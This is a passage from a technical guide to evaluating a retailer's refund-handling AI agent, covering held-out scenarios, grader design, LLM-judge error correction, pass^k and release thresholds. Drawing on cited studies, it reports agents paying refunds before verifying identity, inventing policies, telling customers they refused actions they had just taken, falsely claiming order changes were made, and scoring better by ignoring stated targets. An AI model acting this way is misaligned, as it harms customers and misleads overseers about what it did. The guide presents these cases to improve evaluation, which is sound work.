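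Neither average accounts for how much harm a failure does. Suppose a failure costs 5 euros in a routine case, 20 in an awkward one and 100 in a rare one, and failures currently cost 25,300 euros a month in total. A new version passes 99% of routine cases but only 50% of rare ones. The traffic-weighted pass rate rises slightly, to 94.45%, but the monthly cost also rises, to 29,900 euros. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that automatically tunes the instructions and code around a model. The overall score improved, but the agent could solve fewer of the harder problems.

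The retailer should report severe rare cases separately from other rare cases, because averaging them together could hide a serious failure. For example, the result of a scenario that tests whether the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger should not be averaged with results from scenarios about half-used vouchers.

### Scenarios that nobody tunes against

A team that keeps revising an agent until it passes a known suite may improve only the agent's performance on that suite. For example, an engineer might add the instruction "if a kettle leaks, search by email address". The agent would then pass the kettle scenario, but a customer with a broken toaster would still have to find her order number.

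*Held-out scenarios* guard against this *overfitting*. The team doesn't look at them while changing the agent, and uses them only to check whether an improvement carries over to new cases. *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain divides each category of tests into a set for improving the agent and a held-out set. A person also reads the proposed changes, and often finds instructions that fit only the known tests.

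Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used 89 computing tasks to compare scoring agents on the tasks used to tune them with scoring them on new tasks. An automatic system revised the instructions and tools around three models. When it tuned and scored the agents on the same tasks, the average pass rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. When it tuned them on 45 tasks, used ten others to choose the best version and scored that version on the remaining 34, the average stayed at 63.2%. The gain in the first test was small, but a team that ran only that test would have reported progress.

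A small set of scenarios can exaggerate the gains from tuning an agent, even when those gains are real. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 tasks to choose new instructions, then tested the instructions on 500 tasks about different topics. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24. The new instructions improved 287 of the 500 results but worsened 147.

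With 90 scenarios, the retailer could use 60 for development and hold out 30, a third of each group. Two scenarios based on the same complaint belong in the same set, because otherwise the held-out one is hardly new. Once an engineer has read a held-out failure and fixed it, that scenario belongs in the development set and the retailer needs a new one to hold out.

Scenarios also become outdated. If the retailer shortens its return period to 14 days, a scenario that counts a refund on day 20 as correct will reward an agent for breaking the new rule. Recording which version of the policy each scenario depends on makes outdated scenarios easy to find. Trivedy also recommends "spring cleaning" to remove tests that better models have made pointless. The retailer should be slower to drop a regression test for a severe failure, even if the agent hasn't failed it for a year.

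Held-out scenarios don't help with cases that nobody imagined, because the same people usually write both sets. If the retailer starts selling gift cards in June, none of its existing scenarios will involve them. Someone may add a few before the launch, but these may not cover a customer who wants to return a half-spent card.

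## Grading what the agent did

Suppose a woman asks for a refund on a toaster that broke after ten days. She gives her order number and a new bank account number. The agent opens the order, pays 70 euros into that account, and only then asks for her name and postcode. Both match the order, and the agent tells her the money is on its way. She is the real customer and the amount is right, but the agent broke the retailer's rule to verify identity before doing anything else. A stranger who had found the order number on a discarded parcel would also have received the 70 euros.

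### One conversation, different verdicts

The grader can be code, a model or a person. Each can examine the outcome, the transcript or both, and the verdict in the toaster case depends mostly on what the grader examines.

| Grader | What it examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The refunds table: one payment of 70 euros for the right order | Pass |
| Code | The transcript: an identity check appears somewhere | Pass |
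| Code | The transcript: the identity check succeeded before any other action | Fail |
| LLM judge | The request and the agent's last message | Probably pass |
| LLM judge | The rule and every step, including tool calls | Probably fail |
| Person | The chat as the customer saw it | Probably pass |
| Person | The rule and every step, including tool calls | Probably fail |

The check in the second row is easy to write by mistake. Anthropic's example refund scenario requires tool calls for an identity check, a refund and a confirmation, but doesn't specify their order. A program that only looked for those three calls would pass the agent whatever order it made them in.

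Checking the sequence of actions takes a few more lines of code. The program finds the first successful identity check and fails the agent if it opened the order or paid anyone before that. This works because the identity check is a tool call. If the agent compared the postcode with the record without calling a tool, a person or a model would have to find the comparison in the messages.

Grading with code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. An LLM judge can handle varied wording, but its verdicts can change between runs, and someone has to compare them with experts' verdicts. Human graders are slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore recommends using code where possible, LLM judges where necessary, and people mainly to check the other two.

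An LLM judge can also be cheap. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check transcripts against them. It cost about two cents per transcript, so grading 500 trials would cost the retailer about $10.

### What the judge gets to read

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a fault much like the one in the toaster conversation. The agent worked at a simulated support desk and had to confirm that an order was eligible before refunding it. Mohammadi compared 100 correct runs with 300 runs that each contained one fault inserted by a program. Four of the six kinds of fault, including a skipped eligibility check, did not change the agent's final reply.

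A small judge model that read only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four kinds, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it read was identical in both cases. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

A hundred correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. If 5% of real conversations were faulty, nearly half the alarms from a judge with that rate would be false. The step-by-step judge was also poor at checking the agent's reply. It caught one of the four invented promises to the customer every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. The retailer should ask the judge about promises in a separate question.

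Messages can also contradict the records. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents on conduct rules, and 287 of the runs contained a violation. In 26.1% of these, two judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it would not do something it had just done. Typically the agent carried out a credit withdrawal after the deadline, then said that the deadline had passed. The customer's scripted follow-up assumed a refusal and may have prompted the denial. Still, a judge that read only the messages would have concluded that the agent had enforced the deadline. The retailer's agent would make the same error if it paid a customer on day 34 and then said that the 30-day limit had passed.

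### When the order of steps is a requirement

Anthropic warns against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. In Mohammadi's results, for example, a rule that required the standard sequence caught all 50 faults in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had broken none of the other rules.

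The retailer can limit grading the order of steps to cases where it would object to the order even if everything turned out well. It would object to the toaster refund because the agent paid before confirming who the customer was, and to a 140-euro refund that a supervisor approved after the money had left. It would not care whether the agent read the returns policy before or after looking up the purchase date, as long as the agent did both before deciding, so checking the result is enough for steps like these.

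Grading only the result can change which agent looks best. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 judge the conduct of three models on τ-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of business, contained at least one violation, such as a disallowed action or an invented policy. In the shop scenarios, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking 68% to 61% on results alone, but Kimi led 27% to 16% when the researchers also required proper conduct. They read all 131 suspect successes in the airline scenarios and confirmed violations in about 94%.

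Grading every procedure has the opposite problem, because trivial breaches far outnumber serious ones. Sharma and colleagues found violations in 48 of 58 conversations for which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on τ²-bench. The most common violation by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but no customer would notice. Another model, o4-mini, never did this, but in seven cases it changed an account without authenticating the customer. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives examples of a much newer judge, GPT-6 Sol, rejecting otherwise successful conversations over the same rule against combining messages and tool calls.

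How the retailer combines its checks also matters. Anthropic recommends partial credit, since an agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps diagnose an agent, but it would be misleading in the toaster case. If the refund, the tone and the explanation each score 100 and the identity rule scores 0, the average is 75. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by capping the average at the lowest score on any critical check, so the overall score here would be 0.

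### Satisfied customers, failed tasks

Many companies would rather have a model rate whole conversations than write separate checks. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested how well such ratings match actual success. It ran 25 agent configurations, built from models by six providers, on the airline and shop scenarios of τ²-bench, which produced about 3,700 transcripts. The benchmark's own checks, mainly of the final database, determined whether the agent succeeded.

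A panel of three people rated a separate sample of 150 conversations, without knowing which agent they were reading or whether it had succeeded. The panel was satisfied with 40 of them, giving at least 5 points out of 7. Of those 40, 23 (57.5%) had failed the customer's task, nearly the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample, which included deliberately impaired agents. The panel's satisfaction therefore did not indicate whether the agent had done the job.

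In one of the failures, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple shirt in size S. The agent reported that it had made the changes, but one order was still unchanged in the database. The panel gave the agent 5.5 out of 7. Another agent, which the researchers cut off after a few steps, completed no tasks but still averaged 4.6.

The panel saw only the chat and was told to rate how the service felt. The result is therefore evidence against using satisfaction to measure success, not against human graders in general. It also goes beyond the finding that simulated customers rate agents too generously, because these raters were people.

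An LLM judge with more evidence was better at telling successful conversations from failed ones. Bodhwani and colleagues gave one judge the customer's goal and the full transcript, including tool calls, and told it to put compliance with policy first. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that set. A judge that saw only the chat and rated satisfaction could not tell successes from failures. The first judge still approved many failures in a test with impaired agents, where 68% of all conversations failed and 43.6% of those it approved had failed.

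The better judge also ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking and the ranking by actual success (1 would mean the same order). But much of that correlation came from easy comparisons between strong and weak agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. For larger differences, it did so in under 1% of pairs. The 31% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%) because many pairs involve the same few models.

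Averaging the scores of four judges did not help, since the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Judges also favoured agents from their own model family. Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Claude Opus 4.8's scores were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents on the seven-point scale.

When a company chooses between two versions of its agent, they usually perform similarly. If one handles 87% of refunds correctly and the other 82%, the judge's overall score is a poor way to choose between them. The retailer can count correct refunds directly from its refunds table and use the judge only for questions that code cannot answer.

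### Writing the rubric

A *rubric* is the list of questions or criteria that a judge applies. Anthropic advises giving each dimension to a separate judge instead of asking one judge to grade everything. For the toaster, the retailer could use these questions:

| Question | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did exactly one payment of 70 euros go out for this order? | Code | Refunds table and payment provider's records |
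| Did the identity check succeed before any other action? | Code | Tool calls |
| Does everything the agent said about the refund match the records? | LLM judge | Messages and tool results |
| Did the agent promise anything that the policy does not allow? | LLM judge | Messages and returns policy |
| Did the agent explain when the money would arrive? | LLM judge | Messages |

Every question has a yes-or-no answer and a named source of evidence. A question such as "Was the service good?" has neither.

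A rubric also needs a category for every kind of failure that matters. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the basket or the confirmation of an order. It scored 113 of those conversations as failures of "brand voice", the nearest available category. None of the notes affected the final verdict, because the software that passed or failed a conversation responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, that software had flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

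Judges can also be too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge checked 207 cases for breaches of four policies and flagged 77% of them, while two human annotators found breaches in only 20%. The judge missed four breaches and raised 121 false alarms. If the retailer's judge behaved like this, engineers would spend most of their time reviewing conversations where nothing had gone wrong.

Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. For example, the judge cannot check whether the agent quoted the right arrival date if the payment tool's reply is missing from the transcript. The retailer should send such cases to a person and report them separately. If a judge finds breaches in 60 of 1,000 conversations and answers "Unknown" in another 40, the breach rate based on its verdicts is between 6% and 10%, and counting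 the unknowns as passes would show only the 6%.

The judge should also know what the agent knew. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tells its judge to consider only information that the agent could see, and gives it a list of tool calls compiled by a program. Then an agent that never received the Christmas extension would not lose points for refusing a refund on day 40. The customer would still get the wrong answer, so the retailer needs a separate check of the result to catch the missing information.

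### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the retailer knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true rate of breaches from the judge's count. Luo and Gao use this formula:

observed rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true rate

The judge's true-positive rate is the share of real breaches that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound conversations that it flags. The retailer can estimate both by having experts grade a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts.

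Suppose the judge flags 12% of conversations, catches 80% of real breaches and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations. Then 12% = 5% + 75% × true rate, so the true rate is 7 / 75, or about 9.3%. In 1,500 conversations, that means 140 breaches. The judge flags 180 conversations, of which 112 are real breaches and 68 are sound, and misses the other 28 breaches. The formula corrects only the total, so someone still has to read the 180 flagged conversations to find out which are real breaches.

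*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this correction to a 1978 result by Rogan and Gladen, and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the 5% comes from five false alarms in 100 sound conversations, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With the other figures unchanged, the true breach rate could be from about 13% down to 1%. The retailer would need to grade several hundred sound conversations before relying on the 9.3% estimate.

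Luo and Gao call the difference between the two rates, 75 points in this example, the *net detection rate*. A value of 1 means the judge is perfect, and 0 means its verdicts carry no information. The judge in *PROBE* caught 38 of 42 breaches but also flagged 121 of 165 sound cases, so its net detection rate was about 0.17. The correction divides by this number, so a weak judge magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

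Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* against correcting one model's scores with judge error rates measured on another. One judge had a net detection rate of 0.38 on biology answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one comparison, reusing the error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

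The same could happen when the retailer updates its agent. Suppose both versions commit breaches in 10% of conversations, but the new one writes such reassuring explanations that the judge catches only 60% of its breaches, compared with 80% of the old version's. The judge flags 12.5% of the old version's conversations and 10.5% of the new version's. Applying the old error rates to the new version gives a corrected breach rate of 7.3%, although the true rate is still 10%. Experts therefore need to grade a fresh sample from each version.

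### How accurate are human graders?

All these corrections treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. Luo and Gao measured how accurate ordinary reviewers were at Meta, using more carefully audited labels as the reference. They report results for judging whether two business agents had completed their tasks:

| Agent and measure | Judge alone | Human alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
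| Agent A, recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Agent A, accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B, precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Agent B, recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent B, accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

*Precision* is the share of conversations graded as complete that really were complete. *Recall* is the share of complete conversations that the grader graded as complete. For Agent A, almost half of the conversations that human reviewers marked as complete were incomplete.

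In the combined process, the first reviewer does not see the judge's verdict and so cannot copy it. When the two disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both verdicts and the judge's reasoning. This process scored best on every measure, but some of the gain may come from the stronger reviewer rather than from combining a person with a model. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

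After Meta began auditing the judge, its net detection rate rose from −0.02 to 0.55 for model-capability gaps and from 0.30 to 0.69 for knowledge-coverage gaps. Meta's human review process scored 0.61 and 0.55 on the same measures in the final audit. Luo and Gao suggest that software may be better suited than human reviewers to systematic checks against a business's records. For example, the judge can receive the retailer's returns policy with every conversation, while a tired reviewer might not reopen it each time.

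The first audit came after the judge had been in use for more than a year. The measures for its individual parts had looked acceptable throughout, and human reviewers had been compensating for its errors. A retailer that checks only whether each question in its rubric works could miss the same problem.

Agreement between graders is a weaker test than accuracy, and many studies do not report it properly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The correction matters when most conversations pass, because graders will then often agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 82% agreement, two graders who agree on 91% of conversations score only 0.5, which is half of the possible improvement over chance. Caban proposes a score of at least 0.80 for grading that decides whether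 an agent is released. The Amazon panel came close, with 0.79 for satisfaction, but its ratings had no useful relation to success.

### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it, then 95% after a series of repairs. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's maintainers, separates the causes of the increase.

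The largest gain, from 42% to 78%, came from running the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own software for coding agents, instead of the benchmark's standard software. The maintainers did not know exactly why this helped. The remaining 17 points came from repairing the grading and the tasks. The maintainers marked eight answers correct after checking them by hand, and removed one task because the data it needed was no longer online.

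Some of the grading errors came from a sensible attempt to allow for variation between runs. The maintainers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to almost nothing, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, a grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings.

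When the maintainers built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and grading errors hardly mattered because most answers were wrong anyway. The errors became visible once a capable agent began solving the tasks in ways nobody had expected. As a retailer's agent improves from 60% to 95%, a growing share of its remaining failures will probably come from grading errors. For example, a check that searches for "70.00" in the agent's message would fail an agent that correctly wrote "70 euros" or, in German, "70,00".

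Graders can also reward disobedience. Anthropic describes tasks in which METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, told agents to reach a certain score but passed them only if they exceeded it. Models that ignored the stated target therefore did better than models that stopped at it.

### Reading transcripts

Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts. A failure should seem fair to the person reading them, who should be able to see what the agent did wrong and why it matters. If that person would have accepted the agent's work, the grader needs fixing.

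Someone who reads only the failures will find graders that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. Suppose the retailer runs 500 trials and its graders fail 40. The toaster conversation could be among the 460 passes if nobody has written the check on the order of steps. The retailer could read all 40 failures and a random 60 of the passes, which would take under seven hours at four minutes each. If none of the 60 contains a breach, as many as 5% of the passes could still contain one. Whoever reads the trials needs to see the tool calls and their times next to the chat, because the chat alone would look like good service.

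## Measuring reliability and setting a release threshold

Running the refund agent through 100 scenarios five times each produces 500 results, each a pass or a failure. Before setting a release threshold, the retailer needs to know whether the agent handles the same request consistently and how many breaches the test could have missed by chance, and the overall pass rate doesn't show either.

### pass@k and pass^k

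Besides pass^k, the probability that all k trials of a scenario succeed, testers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one succeeds. The two are equal when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that must behave consistently. A programmer can ask for five versions of a bug fix and keep the one that works, but the retailer can't do this with refunds, because a wrong payment has already left its account.

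pass^k doesn't predict how many customers will be served badly. Most customers make a request once, so the number of monthly failures depends on the average pass rate. pass^k matters when someone can try again. If the agent enforces the 30-day limit in 98% of attempts, a fraudster who opens ten conversations has an 18% chance of getting paid at least once, since 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.82.

Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k with τ-bench, estimate it from n trials of a scenario with c successes:

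pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all scenarios

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. If the agent succeeds in four of five trials, there are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of those choices contain only successes. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 4/10, or 0.4. The estimate of pass@3 is 1, because any three of the five trials include at least one success.

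*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the power k, as in 0.8³ = 0.51, gives too high a result on average. Take an agent that succeeds half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 0.25. In two trials it gets no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.375. The formula above gives 0, 0 and 1, which averages to the correct 0.25. The formula needs at least k trials of every scenario, so a retailer that wants to report pass^10 has to run each one at least ten times.

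### What an average hides

An agent with a 75% pass rate might succeed three times in four on every scenario. Its pass^3 is then 0.75³, or 0.42. Another agent with the same pass rate might always succeed on three quarters of the scenarios and never on the rest, which gives a pass^3 of 0.75. The second agent is more useful to the retailer, which can find out which requests that agent always gets wrong and send them to an employee, whereas the first agent might fail on any request.

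This is also why pass^k has to be calculated for each scenario before averaging. Cubing the overall pass rate treats all scenarios as equally hard. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that even within one scenario, multiplying probabilities is correct only if the runs are independent.

Recent models differ a lot in how their failures are distributed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business workflows, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, with 20 trials of each. Three of the results were:

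| Model | Average pass rate | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on nearly half of the workflows, and its success rate on the others averaged about 36%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every workflow, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the workflows, but it was not dependable. The simulated users were designed to be cooperative, so all the models would probably do worse with real customers.

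### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure reliability more broadly, with twelve metrics in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics | What they would measure at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Whether the same request leads to the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | Tool faults, format changes, rewording | Whether the agent still succeeds when a tool times out, a date format changes or the request has different wording |
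| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (which combines the two) | Whether the agent's stated confidence shows which cases it got right |
| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the consequences are |

Outcome consistency for one scenario is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The final score is the average over all scenarios. Of the two agents with a 75% pass rate, the one that might fail on any scenario scores 0.25, and the one that always fails on the same scenarios scores 1. A high score is therefore desirable only if the pass rate is also high. With five runs, the metric also somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent that succeeds at random half the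 time will score 0.2 on average, not 0.

Robustness to rewording is the agent's success rate on reworded instructions divided by its rate on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 90% of the original instructions and 81% of the reworded ones scores 0.9.

Calibration and discrimination matter if the retailer wants the agent to hand over cases it is unsure about. An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which cases to hand over. The agent also needs good discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence in the cases it gets right than in those it gets wrong.

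The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling, and the 26 τ-bench airline scenarios without known errors. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

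Many models were still sensitive to rewording. Newer models were better calibrated. Their discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the most recent models. The latest models also broke far fewer rules in the airline scenarios. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the retailer would worry about most.

Two benchmarks are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general, and the team ran each one with only one kind of agent software. An LLM judged the violations. The team set the temperature to zero wherever the models allowed it, so agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these results suggest. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing metrics and deciding how to combine them is subjective.

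Unclear instructions can also make an agent's results inconsistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer. When they rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks that a GPT-5-based agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Removing randomness from the choice of tokens helped less reliably, making two of three smaller models more consistent and one less so. If the refund agent passes a scenario in three of five trials, the retailer should first check whether the policy is clear about that case.

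### Are reliability metrics redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately even for highly capable models, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current models don't reach perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Below that level, two models can have the same accuracy while one fails on a fixed set of tasks, which a team can find and guard against, and the other fails on different tasks each time.

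For consistency, the objection becomes fairly strong before accuracy reaches 100%. At an average pass rate of 75%, consistency of outcomes can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. At 99%, it can't be lower than 0.96, so measuring it adds little. Measuring the other dimensions is still useful, because a 99% pass rate on one set of wordings doesn't guarantee a similar rate on another, and in the remaining 1% the agent might forget a confirmation email or give a customer's address to a stranger.

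High accuracy on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that across 23,392 runs, reliability fell faster than task complexity rose. A retailer that tests its agent only on single refunds would miss this drop if customers also ask for two exchanges and a change of address in one conversation.

### How much a clean result proves

If the agent commits no violations in 300 independent trials, its true violation rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance is smaller. The retailer can therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. With 10,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate would mean about 100 violations a month.

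If an agent completes n trials without a failure, we can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. The costs below are based on the 61 cents per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid in 2024.

| Trials without a violation | Highest plausible rate | Violations a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | $183 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $1,830 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | $18,300 |

A single violation in 300 trials raises the highest plausible violation rate to about 1.6%. An imperfect judge raises it too. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% even if it flags none in 300 trials.

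Standard software can make an agent's measured reliability look more certain than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, points out that the usual estimate of the standard error is zero when every trial succeeds. A report might then give "100% ± 0%" after ten trials, although an agent that fails one time in ten would pass all ten about 35% of the time.

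Retesting until a test shows no violations also weakens the evidence. An agent with a violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing a 300-trial test without a violation. If the team makes ten ineffective changes and runs a new test after each, the chance that at least one test has no violations is 40%.

### Repeated trials are not new scenarios

The 1% figure assumes 300 different situations, drawn at random from the kind of work the agent will do. If the retailer instead runs 30 scenarios ten times each, it also has 300 trials, but they may provide much less evidence about new situations. In the worst case, the agent behaves the same way every time it meets a given situation, so the nine repeats of each scenario add no information. Thirty scenarios without a violation are then consistent with a violation rate as high as 9.5%, or 950 conversations a month.

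The same problem affects the average pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found an average success rate of 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of only 2.5 points, so the result looked almost three times as precise as it was. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

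The uncertainty has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / trials per scenario) / number of scenarios

More trials per scenario shrink only the variance within scenarios, while more scenarios shrink both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A second trial of each scenario then reduces the total variance by a third, and four trials reduce it by half, but no number of trials can reduce it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, the retailer could spend 400 trials in these ways:

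| Scenarios | Trials of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Running many scenarios once each gives the best estimate of how often the agent will succeed on new requests. Repeated runs are still necessary to measure pass^k and for regression tests, where the retailer cares about the particular scenarios being tested.

Similar scenarios also provide less information than independent ones. In one reading test that Miller examined, 9,622 questions covered only 588 passages, and the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Ten variations on the leaking-kettle complaint are closer to one scenario than to ten. Running more trials cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection of scenarios, such as one with no customers who paid by voucher.

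### Comparing two versions

When the retailer changes the agent, it should run both versions on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose each version runs each scenario once, and the old version passes 160 of 200 while the new one passes 170. If the retailer treats these results as two separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in pass rate runs from −2.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the new version might be worse.

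Some scenarios are hard for both versions, though, and this shared difficulty cancels out in a paired comparison. What matters is how many scenarios changed:

| Only the new version passes | Only the old version passes | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | +0.9 to +9.1 points |
| 24 | 14 | −1.0 to +11.0 points |

In both rows, the new version passes ten more scenarios. The first row is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but in the second, so many results changed in both directions that the net gain could be chance. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use for such comparisons, divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. This gives 100/18 = 5.6 for the first row and 100/38 = 2.6 for the second, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With several trials per scenario, they also compare the number of successes on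 each scenario, which can detect an improvement from two successes in five to four in five.

The average success rate can rise even when some scenarios get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after additional training on 104 banking tasks. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but it fell on 28 tasks. Many of these changes were small enough to be noise. The retailer should therefore rerun the four scenarios that only its old version passed. If one of them involves the identity check and the new version keeps failing it, the overall improvement does not justify releasing it.

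### Setting the thresholds

A statement such as "the agent is 94% reliable" is incomplete. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence. For example, the retailer might claim, based on tests of a particular version, that its agent mishandles fewer than 8% of refund requests that customers type in German or English. This claim would not cover phone calls.

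The definition of failure has to cover handovers, where the agent passes a case to a person. Pan and colleagues count a handover as reliable behaviour when the system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. The retailer should do the same for unclear cases, but count a handover as a failure if the agent could easily have settled the request. Otherwise, an agent could meet any threshold by handing over every case.

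Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial to full use, as in aviation. They also propose stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to an employee who checks its work, but is unacceptable if nobody does.

For ordinary errors, such as refusing a valid refund, the retailer can set a maximum rate based on what they cost and how often its own staff make them. A maximum rate is less suitable for serious errors, such as giving a customer's details to a stranger, because nobody at the retailer would agree to allow ten a month. But no practical test can prove that the rate is zero. The retailer can instead stop the release after one confirmed serious breach until the team has removed its cause, and require enough trials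 without a breach to rule out frequent ones.

| | An employee approves every decision | The agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | At most 15% of conversations | At most 8% of conversations |
| Serious breaches | None in 300 different scenarios | None in 3,000 different scenarios |

If the employee catches half of the ordinary errors, a 15% error rate falls to 7.5% for customers, about the same as the limit for an agent acting alone. The retailer would have to measure what share of errors its employees catch.

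### A release decision

The retailer tests its agent on 600 different scenarios, once each, and weights the results by traffic.

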